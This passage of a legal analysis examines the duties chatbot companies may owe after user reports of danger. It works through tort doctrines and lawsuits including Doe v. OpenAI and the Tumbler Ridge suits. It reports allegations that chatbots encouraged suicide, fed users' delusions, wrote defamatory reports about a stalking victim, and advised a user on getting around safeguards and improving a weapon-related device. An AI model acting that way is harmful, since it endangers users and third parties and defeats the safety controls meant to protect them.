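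At least one court has accepted a duty of this kind. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 rulings in the Character.AI case over the 14-year-old's death. Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, ruled at the pleading stage that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim.

### The Rowland factors

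A California judge can still make an exception to the default duty under a test from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). In that case, a tenant knew that a bathroom tap had a cracked handle but did not warn a guest, who injured his hand when it broke. The California Supreme Court declined to decide the case by old distinctions between types of visitor and listed seven considerations that might justify an exception: the foreseeability of harm, the certainty that the plaintiff suffered injury, the closeness of the connection between conduct and injury, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden of a duty on the defendant and the community, and insurance.

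The judge applies these factors to a whole category of conduct rather than to one company's behaviour. In Nomi's case the category might be companies that keep offering a chatbot unchanged after a credible report that it encourages suicide. The company would prefer a wider category, such as software providers whose users harm themselves, because many of those providers had no warning.

Foreseeability is the most important of the factors about the injury itself. Groban stressed that judges must consider what defendants could have foreseen at the time, since almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. Nowatzki's ticket makes foreseeability fairly easy for a plaintiff to show, because a reasonable company that read it would expect that some other user might actually be suicidal. A vague remark that a model "felt" off would help a plaintiff much less.

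Certainty of injury matters mainly when the only harm is intangible, such as emotional distress. It is not an issue when someone is physically injured or dies, but a user who alleges only psychological harm, as Hebert does, is in a weaker position.

The company has a better argument that its conduct was not closely connected to the injury, because suicide involves a decision by the user. California courts have found no duty where the harm resulted from other people's independent choices. For example, a church that told visitors to park across a busy street owed no duty to protect them from traffic as they crossed. But a decision the chatbot encouraged is hardly independent of it. The company's argument is stronger if the chatbot only repeated information the user could easily have found elsewhere.

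A user report probably affects moral blame the most. Ordinary carelessness is generally not enough to change the outcome. Groban's examples of what can count include actually knowing about a hidden danger and failing to take reasonable measures against it. That closely describes a company that reads a ticket like Nowatzki's and changes nothing. Few people who download a companion app expect it to recommend suicide, so the danger is hidden from most users.

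But companies can have good reasons for refusing a particular safety control. The *Gilead* court found little moral blame partly because drug makers may delay a product for neutral or even worthy reasons. Glimpse AI's representative gave a worthy reason for refusing the hard stop, but not for leaving out the crisis-line message.

The goal of preventing future harm usually favours a duty, because liability makes carelessness expensive, but it can weigh against one if the duty would itself cause harm. A company could argue that fear of lawsuits would make every chatbot refuse to talk about suicide, leaving some lonely users with nobody to tell. This concern is serious, but it bears more on how much care a company owes than on whether it owes any, since a duty of reasonable care would not force every company to adopt the hard stop.

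In weighing the burden of a duty, the court looks mainly at the cost of complying with it, not the cost of being sued for breaking it. Groban compared several earlier cases. Putting defibrillators in Target's stores and training staff to use them would have been considerably more than a minor burden, whereas a drug company that already had to keep its warning label accurate took on little extra burden by owing the same care to people who took generic copies. Showing a crisis-line message is much closer to the warning-label case. Investigating every report would cost more, especially for a small company, and monitoring conversations would reduce users' privacy.

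Insurance is the hardest factor to assess because insurers have only a short history of chatbot claims to base prices on. In *Gilead*, the court worried that higher premiums could make medicines unaffordable for the people who needed them most. Losing access to a companion app because its price rose would usually be a smaller loss.

Taken together, the factors give a California judge little reason to exempt a company that has received a credible report, at least when a user is physically injured. The analysis is harder when the injured person is a third party.

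### Warning and repairing after release

The default duty does not settle what the company must do about a product that people are already using. Many courts look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement has no force of its own until a court adopts it. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for failing to warn about a danger after the sale, whether or not the product was defective when sold. The plaintiff must show that a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which depends on four conditions:

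- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- the seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A golf cart case shows how a complaint can matter under these conditions. In July 2003, a lawyer wrote to the manufacturer, Textron, for the family of someone who had died after falling off the back of one of its carts. The family asked for a warning on the back. According to the federal district court in New Hampshire (*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, 2012), Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on inside the company. Three years later, Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a Textron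 cart at a speedway and was seriously injured. The only warning was on the dashboard, where a passenger on the back would not see it.

The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would accept section 10, and allowed Jenks's side to present evidence of a continuing duty to warn. Textron objected that the people involved already knew the danger. The judge answered that the condition concerns what a reasonable seller would assume users know, not what the victim actually knew. He did not rule that Textron was liable, and said he would instruct the jury on the duty only if the evidence at trial was enough to support the claim.

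Nowatzki's ticket resembles the family's letter, although nobody had died. The ticket would help prove that Glimpse AI knew of the risk. The company might say that other users knew too, because some had discussed the problem on Discord. But many users presumably never read those posts, and a moderator had removed Nowatzki's own.

The duty to warn users about a product after its sale used to alarm manufacturers. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes commentators who called it "timeless" and a "monster duty", since a maker might have to keep issuing warnings for as long as anyone used the product. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) explains that opponents point to the difficulty of tracing products that change hands, while supporters answer that makers are best placed to learn of new dangers and tell consumers. A chatbot company rarely has trouble reaching its users,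 because it can show them a message the next time they open the app.

A user may not be able to act on the message. A warning that a companion chatbot may encourage suicide could help a parent or someone choosing an app, but it is a poor substitute for fixing the chatbot when the reader is already in crisis.

The Restatement sets out a much narrower duty to repair or withdraw products. Under section 11, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily. In either case, the seller must also have failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. A user's report alone does not create this duty, however serious the danger it describes.

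California is more generous to plaintiffs. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025) covers negligent failure to recall or retrofit a product, meaning to take it back or to fix it where it is. The plaintiff must prove that:

- the defendant made, distributed or sold the product;
- it knew or should have known that the product was dangerous, or likely to be, in foreseeable use;
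- it became aware of the defect after the sale;
- it failed to recall or retrofit the product, or to warn of the danger;
- a reasonable company would have recalled or retrofitted it;
- the plaintiff suffered harm, and the failure was a substantial factor in causing it.

A company can have a duty to act without a government order. The instruction's notes describe *Balido v. Improved Machinery* (1972), in which a manufacturer told the owners of its equipment about safety problems and offered to correct them for $500. The California Court of Appeal concluded that a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent. A chatbot company might face a similar argument if it offered a crisis feature only to paying subscribers. Another case in the notes held that a manufacturer cannot shift responsibility for safety to dealers or buyers. That would be a problem for a company that left the feature switched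 off and expected users to find it.

### A product that stays with the company

These rules suit a machine that leaves the factory and then belongs to someone else. Most chatbot users never take possession of the model. They send a message, and the company's system produces a reply using whatever version is running that day.

A court could treat the day a user signed up as the sale and everything afterwards as post-sale, or it could treat the company as supplying the chatbot afresh each time someone uses it. The choice affects what the hypothetical user hurt in March 2025 has to prove. If the company supplies the chatbot afresh in March, it does so knowing about the January ticket, and the ordinary duties to design carefully and warn already apply. The user would not need section 10 or the California recall claim. The recall claim might not fit anyway, because it requires the company to have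 learned of the defect after the sale.

It seems more realistic to describe a chatbot as continuously supplied. The law has been slow to require recalls largely because finding the owners, collecting the products and replacing parts can be very expensive. A company that runs its own chatbot avoids most of that expense, as OpenAI did when it rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The argument carries some risk for plaintiffs, since a continuously supplied chatbot sounds more like a service than a product.

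A company that can change a chatbot overnight may still not know what the right change is. OpenAI's faulty update also reached people quickly, and a rushed safety control could cause new problems for users who were doing well. A company may reasonably need time to reproduce a failure and test a fix, but that is a better reason to delay changing the model than to delay a simple warning while engineers work on the fix.

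Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run their own copies. Such a company may be unable to alter copies that people have already downloaded, or even to find out who has them. Its duty to warn may then matter more than any duty to repair.

### Gilead and the safer product left undeveloped

A company may also be working on a safer version when it receives a complaint. The California Supreme Court considered a related problem in the *Gilead* litigation over two HIV drugs, TDF and TAF. Gilead won approval to sell a medicine based on TDF in October 2001. It then compared TAF with TDF in a 14-day trial with 30 patients, and announced in 2004 that it had stopped developing TAF. It resumed development in 2010 and won approval in 2015.

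Patients who took TDF sued over kidney, bone and tooth injuries. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and held it back until TDF's patent had nearly expired, to profit fully from both. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, but claimed that Gilead was negligent in not offering TAF sooner. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to continue in 2024.

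The California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026, by six votes to one. It held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to commercialise an allegedly safer alternative. Groban reasoned that a small early trial could not reliably show that TAF was safer. Even a promising drug might fail in larger trials, or regulators or doctors might reject it. A duty to continue would also force companies to spend heavily on uncertain improvements to existing treatments, and might discourage them from studying alternatives.

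Justice Evans, dissenting, accused the majority of giving drug makers "sweeping immunity". She argued that the ordinary duty should apply when a company knows that an alternative is significantly safer and just as effective, and that a jury should decide what Gilead knew.

The court seriously doubted that a manufacturer can ever be negligent towards someone injured by a non-defective product, but did not settle the point. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have held that the plaintiff must always prove a defect. The majority also left open whether manufacturers outside the drug industry have a duty to replace a non-defective product with a safer one, though it warned that such a duty could have far-reaching consequences. It gave the example of a car maker sued for not introducing automatic emergency braking sooner.

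A chatbot company can use *Gilead* against a plaintiff who admits that the current chatbot is acceptable and complains only that the company had a safer, unreleased model. Most people injured after a company ignored a report would instead argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is defective, and Groban wrote that ordinary defect claims remain available. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF not having completed large-scale testing or won approval. A chatbot company, by contrast, can add a crisis-line message without federal approval or a clinical trial costing millions of dollars.

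*Gilead* still limits the legal effect of a user report. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, evidence that the company ignored a complaint will probably not make up for a failure to prove a defect. But a company that avoids product liability by calling its chatbot a service may find *Gilead* less useful, because the defect requirement comes from product liability law. The plaintiff could then rely on the general duty in section 1714.

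### When the company's reply creates a duty

A company can also take on a duty through its reply to a user's report. Negligent undertaking means promising or starting to protect someone and doing it carelessly. Under section 323 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, the defendant must have undertaken a service, paid or unpaid, that it should recognise as necessary for the other person's protection. It is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm happened because the person relied on the undertaking.

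The best-known internet case about a broken promise of this kind involved Yahoo. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude pictures, and she asked Yahoo to remove them. Two months later they were still there, and a local news programme prepared a story. As Brooks Pierce's *New Limits Section 230 Immunity* recounts, a Yahoo representative called Barnes the day before the broadcast, asked her to fax the request again and promised to "personally walk the statement over" to the people responsible. The profiles stayed up, and Barnes sued.

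In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Barnes's negligent undertaking claim. Section 230 protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content, and removing a profile is something a publisher does. But the court allowed a claim for promissory estoppel, which enforces a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a full contract. In *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc.* (2024), Judge Siler explained that Barnes's undertaking claim blamed Yahoo for failing to remove content, while her estoppel claim blamed it for breaking its promise.

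*Estate of Bride* concerned Yolo, an anonymous messaging app for teenagers that worked through Snapchat. Yolo told new users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had about ten million active users and no more than ten staff. Carson Bride received a stream of humiliating messages, searched the internet for ways to identify the senders, and died by suicide in June 2020. His mother later wrote to Yolo's law enforcement address, but the email bounced. She got an automatic reply from its customer service address saying she would receive an answer, but she never did.

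The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the families' product liability claims but not their claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do. Siler wrote that the statute does not immunise companies from "breaking their promises". He left Yolo free to argue that its statements were warnings to bullies and not promises to the plaintiffs.

The case eventually failed on that argument, even though Yolo had stopped defending itself. In *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) reports that the trial judge twice refused to give the plaintiffs a judgment, then dismissed their claims in May 2026. The judge found terms such as "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce, thought Yolo had been addressing bullies, not their victims, and did not accept that the plaintiffs were justified in relying on the statements. Goldman thinks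 the appeals court gave the families false hope. They could still appeal the dismissal.

If Nomi's support specialist had answered "we will take action", Nowatzki would have had a stronger argument than Yolo's users that the company was addressing him. But that promise names no action or date, so a court might find it as vague as Yolo's threats. "We will add the 988 message to every conversation about suicide this week" would be much easier to enforce.

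Even that promise might not help the user who got hurt in March, because someone who never saw Nowatzki's ticket could not have relied on the answer to it. The user would have a better case if Glimpse AI had made the same promise publicly and the user had kept using Nomi because of it. The case would also be stronger if the company had started to install the message and made the chatbot more dangerous in the process. Merely failing to make the chatbot safer would not normally count as increasing the risk.

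The specialist said the company did not want to "censor" its AI, and the representative welcomed good-faith reports. Neither promised to protect users or fix anything, so a negligent undertaking claim based on either statement would be weak. Despite the refusal, the company still has the duty that comes from building and running Nomi, and the refusal is useful evidence that it understood the request and made a choice. A broken promise could be equally damaging in front of a jury, because it suggests that the company agreed something was wrong.

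### Whether promising nothing is safer

After Barnes's case went back to the trial court, Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo! Opinion on Remand* (2009), a law firm's commentary, presented the case as a warning to websites not to let employees make promises they cannot keep. That is sensible legal advice, but it suggests an objection to the whole approach, which is that a company that tries to help ends up worse off in court than one that does not answer. If Yahoo had ignored Barnes completely, she would have had no promise to enforce.

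The objection is strongest for companies like Yahoo, because Section 230 barred Barnes's other main claim and left the promise as the only way to hold Yahoo liable. It is weaker for a chatbot company, which may not be able to use Section 230 because its own system produces the replies. The duties to design carefully and warn also apply whether or not anyone answers the user's report. Staying silent protects the company from a claim about a broken promise, but the company has still been told of the danger, and its silence may increase the moral blame.

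A company can also reply without taking on much risk. It can confirm that it received the report, give the user a crisis line number and say that it has not decided whether to change the product. If it promises a review, it has to carry one out with reasonable care, but a prudent company would probably review a report about suicide anyway.

The law may reward vague promises more than silence. Goldman's *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices* contrasts the Yolo appeal with a later Ninth Circuit case about the dating app Grindr. In the Grindr case, the court treated a statement about a "safe and secure environment" as a description of the company's moderation policy, so the plaintiff could not use it to avoid Section 230. A company that advertises a caring, safe companion may therefore attract anxious users without promising anything they can enforce,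 but if a support worker promises a specific fix by Friday, users can sue over that promise.

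## What a company owes people its users may harm

A person attacked by a chatbot user is in a weaker legal position against the developer than the user is. American courts start from the rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it may endanger. If a woman hears her neighbour threaten his brother and tells no one, the brother usually cannot sue her after the neighbour attacks him.

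The main exceptions apply when the defendant had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, handed a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, or increased the danger itself. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes, the California Supreme Court explained that the Rowland factors can limit a duty but cannot create one.

### Therapists and *Tarasoff*

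In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

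Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that the special relationship between therapist and patient creates a duty to people the patient may harm. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lawyers often call this a duty to warn, but depending on the facts, reasonable care might also mean calling the police or doing something else.

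The same court limited this duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable person.

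Most states now impose a mandatory *Tarasoff* duty on therapists. According to LawAI, another 17 allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and only four have no version of the rule. In the same commentary, which Lawfare also carries, LawAI asks whether AI companies should have a similar duty once they determine that a user is seriously dangerous. It considers the *Tarasoff* duty adaptable enough to cover new relationships.

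The comparison with therapists is partly apt, because a chatbot company may hold a word-for-word record of what a dangerous person said and can cut off that person's access. But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and its employees don't read most of their conversations. The comparison is stronger once an employee has reviewed a particular account, because the company has then made some kind of assessment. No American court appears to have extended *Tarasoff* to a chatbot company yet.

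### Entrustment and increased risk

Negligent entrustment means giving a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Liability depends heavily on what the supplier knew about the recipient, so a warning from a relative can decide the case.

In June 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a gun, and within an hour the daughter had shot and killed her father. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a negligent entrustment claim against the shop could proceed.

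Delana's call closely resembles a user report about a dangerous user, but a chatbot is not much like a gun. The Restatement (Second) of Torts describes entrustment as supplying a "chattel", or movable object, and covers the physical harm that results. A company can argue that it supplies a service, and that most of what a chatbot does is harmless even when an angry person uses it. But the gun shop lost control of the gun when the daughter walked out with it, while a chatbot company supplies its product again every day and can suspend an account at any time, so even a late report is useful.

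The exception for increasing the danger may suit chatbots better. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the station. The teenagers chose to drive badly, but the station had set up the race, so it could be liable even without a special relationship with them.

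A plaintiff who can show that a chatbot encouraged an attack will argue that the company contributed to the danger rather than merely failing to stop the attacker. The company will respond that the user was already dangerous and that it only failed to notice. Which account is more accurate depends largely on the chat logs.

### The allegations in *Doe v. OpenAI*

A San Francisco woman relied on several of these theories when she sued OpenAI as Jane Doe. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. After the relationship ended, he allegedly used GPT-4o to write dozens of clinical-looking reports about her, including one that gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He allegedly sent reports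 to her family, friends and business contacts.

The complaint gives these dates:

- **28 August 2025:** OpenAI's automated system flags the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and OpenAI deactivates it. He appeals. OpenAI tells him the same day that it has carefully reviewed the account and upholds the decision.
- **29 August:** A member of the safety team reverses the decision. OpenAI emails the man to say that it deactivated the account incorrectly, apologises and restores his access.
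- **By 31 August:** He asks OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team to restore his paid subscription, and includes a link to a report with Doe's full name in the title. The team advises him to check that he has logged into the right account. He answers that this is "a matter of life or death" and that he is writing 215 scientific papers. OpenAI later restores the subscription.
- **13 November:** Doe writes to the same team. She names the man, gives his email address, calls him her stalker and asks for a permanent ban.
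- **14 November:** A support worker replies that her report is "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI is reviewing it. She hears nothing more.
- **15 November to 6 January 2026:** The man leaves increasingly threatening voicemails. On 31 December he uses ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that Doe may be dead, and sends it to her and her family.
- **January 2026:** Police arrest him. He faces four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court later finds him incompetent to stand trial.
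- **8 April:** A criminal court orders his release because the state did not move him to a mental health facility in time.
- **9 April:** Doe sues OpenAI.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Doe had not seen the man's chat logs when she sued, and her lawyers relied on emails he had copied to her and on reports he had sent. The complaint's introduction says the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the safety employee restored it in August, but the evidence for those titles is a screenshot from about 25 September, which does not prove that the employee could have seen them. The second title may not concern violence, because the man's theories about breathing included a paper on sleep apnoea in pregnancy. The complaint does not say what set off the weapons flag. The employee may have correctly concluded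 that the man was not building a weapon but missed everything else that was wrong.

Doe's own report is much stronger evidence of notice. It identified the user and the victim, and OpenAI could have checked it against the account. The company might have worried that an angry former partner was making a false accusation, especially as the user had told OpenAI that he was the one being abused. But he had also sent OpenAI a link to one of the reports.

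Doe's report described harassment but did not mention any threat to kill her, and the explicit threats came later. If OpenAI had been a therapist, the report alone would probably not have met California's statutory test. Still, Doe wrote that the man's stalking was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable", and OpenAI had flagged the same account in August. A reasonable company would probably have looked at the account again.

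A duty to warn would not have helped Doe much either, because she already knew who was stalking her. She needed somebody at OpenAI to review the stalker's account and suspend it.

### Six claims and an emergency order

Doe makes six claims:

- negligent entrustment, for restoring the man's access and leaving it in place;
- negligence, for designing GPT-4o carelessly and failing to investigate her report;
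- strict product liability for a design defect;
- strict product liability for failure to warn;
- negligent failure to warn;
- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, partly because ChatGPT allegedly practised psychology without a licence.

The entrustment claim fits the alleged facts unusually well because OpenAI took the chatbot away from the man and then gave it back. In most such cases, the plaintiff can complain only that the company never acted. The negligence claim is also fairly strong on what OpenAI knew, since it covers both the August reversal and the silence after November.

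The introduction says that OpenAI promised Doe "appropriate action", but the complaint's fuller account of the email quotes the company as saying it was "carefully reviewing the information provided". That statement would be weak support for a claim of negligent undertaking, which Doe does not make.

Besides damages, she asks for an injunction requiring OpenAI to promptly review credible reports of stalking and threats, and to document its reasons before reversing a safety flag. These requirements seem easier to define than some of the others she requests, such as preventing ChatGPT from ever reinforcing a delusion.

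On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court issued a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court was due to consider a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The lawyers could use the logs to establish what the reviewer saw in August.

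OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, the day before Doe sued, when it was first informed of the situation. If OpenAI meant the stalking, this is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, but it may have meant the man's imminent release. In an earlier statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had suspended the relevant accounts "with current information" and was reviewing the complaint.

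Doe's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge had done in less than a working day what OpenAI had refused to do for months. The order shows that a suspension takes little effort. But a judge can issue a temporary order to prevent harm before deciding who is right, so the order does not establish that OpenAI owed Doe a duty. No court appears to have ruled on that question as of early December 2026.

### Eugene Volokh's objection

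Doe's case may be weakest on her injuries. In *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy), law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that most of her claims will succeed. She alleges panic attacks, constant fear and thoughts of suicide. He accepts that these are serious, but they appear to be purely emotional harm. Product liability generally requires physical injury to a person or property, and negligence law compensates purely emotional harm only in a narrow range of cases. He also raises a First Amendment objection.

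Doe has a partial answer in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber* (1993), brought by people who feared cancer after toxic waste contaminated their water. The California Supreme Court did not require an existing physical injury, but it said the defendant's breach must usually at least threaten one. Doe can argue that leaving a stalker with a tool that fed his obsession threatened her with physical injury. She also alleges damage to her business and reputation, but negligence law is often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses as well.

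Volokh suggests defamation, a claim the plaintiff did not make. A person can recover for emotional distress caused by a false and damaging statement of fact without showing physical injury. A statement to one other person is enough, so ChatGPT's reports could qualify even before the man forwarded them. OpenAI might also be liable for the forwarding if that was reasonably foreseeable.

Her November report would be valuable in a defamation case because in it she told OpenAI that he was circulating the documents, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised if he continued. Volokh notes that the wording of each report would matter a great deal. A judge might treat an integrity score of 26% as an opinion that nobody can prove false, but an accusation that Doe lied in a particular conversation is closer to a statement of fact.

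### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. The injury is clear in the lawsuits over her death. Soelberg had talked with ChatGPT for hundreds of hours, and his estate alleges that the chatbot encouraged his belief that his family was spying on him and that his mother was trying to kill him.

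First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco in December 2025. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. The estates make the same types of claim, including design defect, failure to warn and wrongful death. Soelberg is the attacker in the first suit and a user harmed by the product in the second.

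OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it was so similar to the state case. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He thought the state case might not resolve the federal one, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself "may not be the same risk" as the danger to his mother.

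Seeborg was deciding whether two lawsuits could proceed at the same time, and he did not rule on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. But his distinction would affect how useful a user report is as evidence. A report like Nowatzki's, about a chatbot encouraging suicide, would help Soelberg's estate much more than the estate of his mother, Adams. Her estate would want evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot could turn users against other people. OpenAI's admission that the withdrawn GPT-4o update fuelled users' anger would help her estate somewhat.

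Lyons alleges that OpenAI knew about the risks to mentally ill users and rushed through or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. This would show that OpenAI knew about risks in its product, but not that it had been warned about Soelberg. The two estates may not need to show such a warning, because both say that ChatGPT itself made the danger worse, though they will have to prove this. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims in cases like this to depend on causation.

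### The Florida State University shooting

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. The widow has replied, in part to reject OpenAI's free speech defence. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that a survivor also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026.

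OpenAI's argument is a good answer to the claim that it should have called the police, because a company cannot report a plan it does not know about, even if the messages are on its servers. The plaintiffs could say that a careful company would have used software to look for signs of an attack, but they would then be asking the court to require surveillance of every user.

The argument is less convincing against a claim about design. A car maker doesn't know which of its customers will crash, but it still has to think about crashes. A chatbot company can likewise foresee that some user will ask for help with an attack, without knowing who. If ChatGPT gave the gunman useful help, the fact that OpenAI didn't know who he was would not explain why it made that help available to anyone.

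A lawsuit from November 2026 falls between these situations. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a personalised plan to murder him. Anyone who read the conversation would have known who the intended victim was. If software alone processed it, a court would have to decide whether the company knew anything.

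### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

According to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's automated review system flagged conversations in June 2025 in which a user described scenarios involving gun violence, and around a dozen employees debated whether to tell the authorities. The company decided not to tell them and banned her account, but she opened another one.

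Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. He did not concede in the letter that the law had required OpenAI to do so.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have reported Van Rootselaar to the company. The warning came from OpenAI's own software, and some employees took it seriously enough to argue about contacting the police. OpenAI is not known to have had as much warning about the Florida gunman. Van Rootselaar's case differs from Doe's report in that published accounts do not say the conversations named a victim or a school.

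What the employees concluded is in dispute. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived the shooting with critical injuries, filed the first lawsuit for her family in British Columbia on 9 March. She alleges that moderators identified an imminent risk of serious harm (Tech Newsday, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Victims' families filed seven more suits in April, and survivors filed another 30 in one week in September (The New York Times, 2026). The provincial government has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.

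*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the September suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI says Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. The motive could matter for punitive damages, but it matters less for duty, because a company that owed a duty could breach it in good faith.

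### OpenAI's answer to the Tumbler Ridge suits

In September, OpenAI first argued that the California suits belonged in British Columbia. It has also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. In a motion that became public on 7 December, it denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

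The motion describes *Tarasoff* narrowly, and on that reading OpenAI has a good chance. Like the offender in *Thompson*, Van Rootselaar may not have identified anyone for the company to warn. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have visited her without knowing whom she might attack. But to accept that reply, a court would have to extend *Tarasoff* twice, first to a chatbot company and then to victims whom nobody could have identified.

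The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that ChatGPT increased the danger. Two Mother Jones articles reported that it advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, and that it praised and later helped improve a weapon-related device she had made. The plaintiffs also say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to obtain.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the user's requests over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she get professional help. After a series of cautious replies, she complained about the newer updates and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

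These figures help OpenAI show that its safety controls often worked and that it was not trying to encourage her. They are less helpful on the question of what OpenAI knew, because a user who triggers 1,800 refusals is unusual, and a plaintiff can ask why nobody looked at her second account. The refusals also do not cancel out the replies that allegedly helped her, since one useful answer about a weapon may do more harm than many refusals prevent. The court will need to know which requests ChatGPT refused, and when.

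Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet ruled on the duty. On 3 December she refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs entirely, allowing only narrow redactions of material such as operational advice about weapons. More of the conversations should become public, and outsiders will be better able to judge both sides' summaries.

### False alarms

Even if these plaintiffs deserve to win, a general duty to warn could also cause harm. Serious violence is rare, so even accurate software would flag many harmless people as dangerous.

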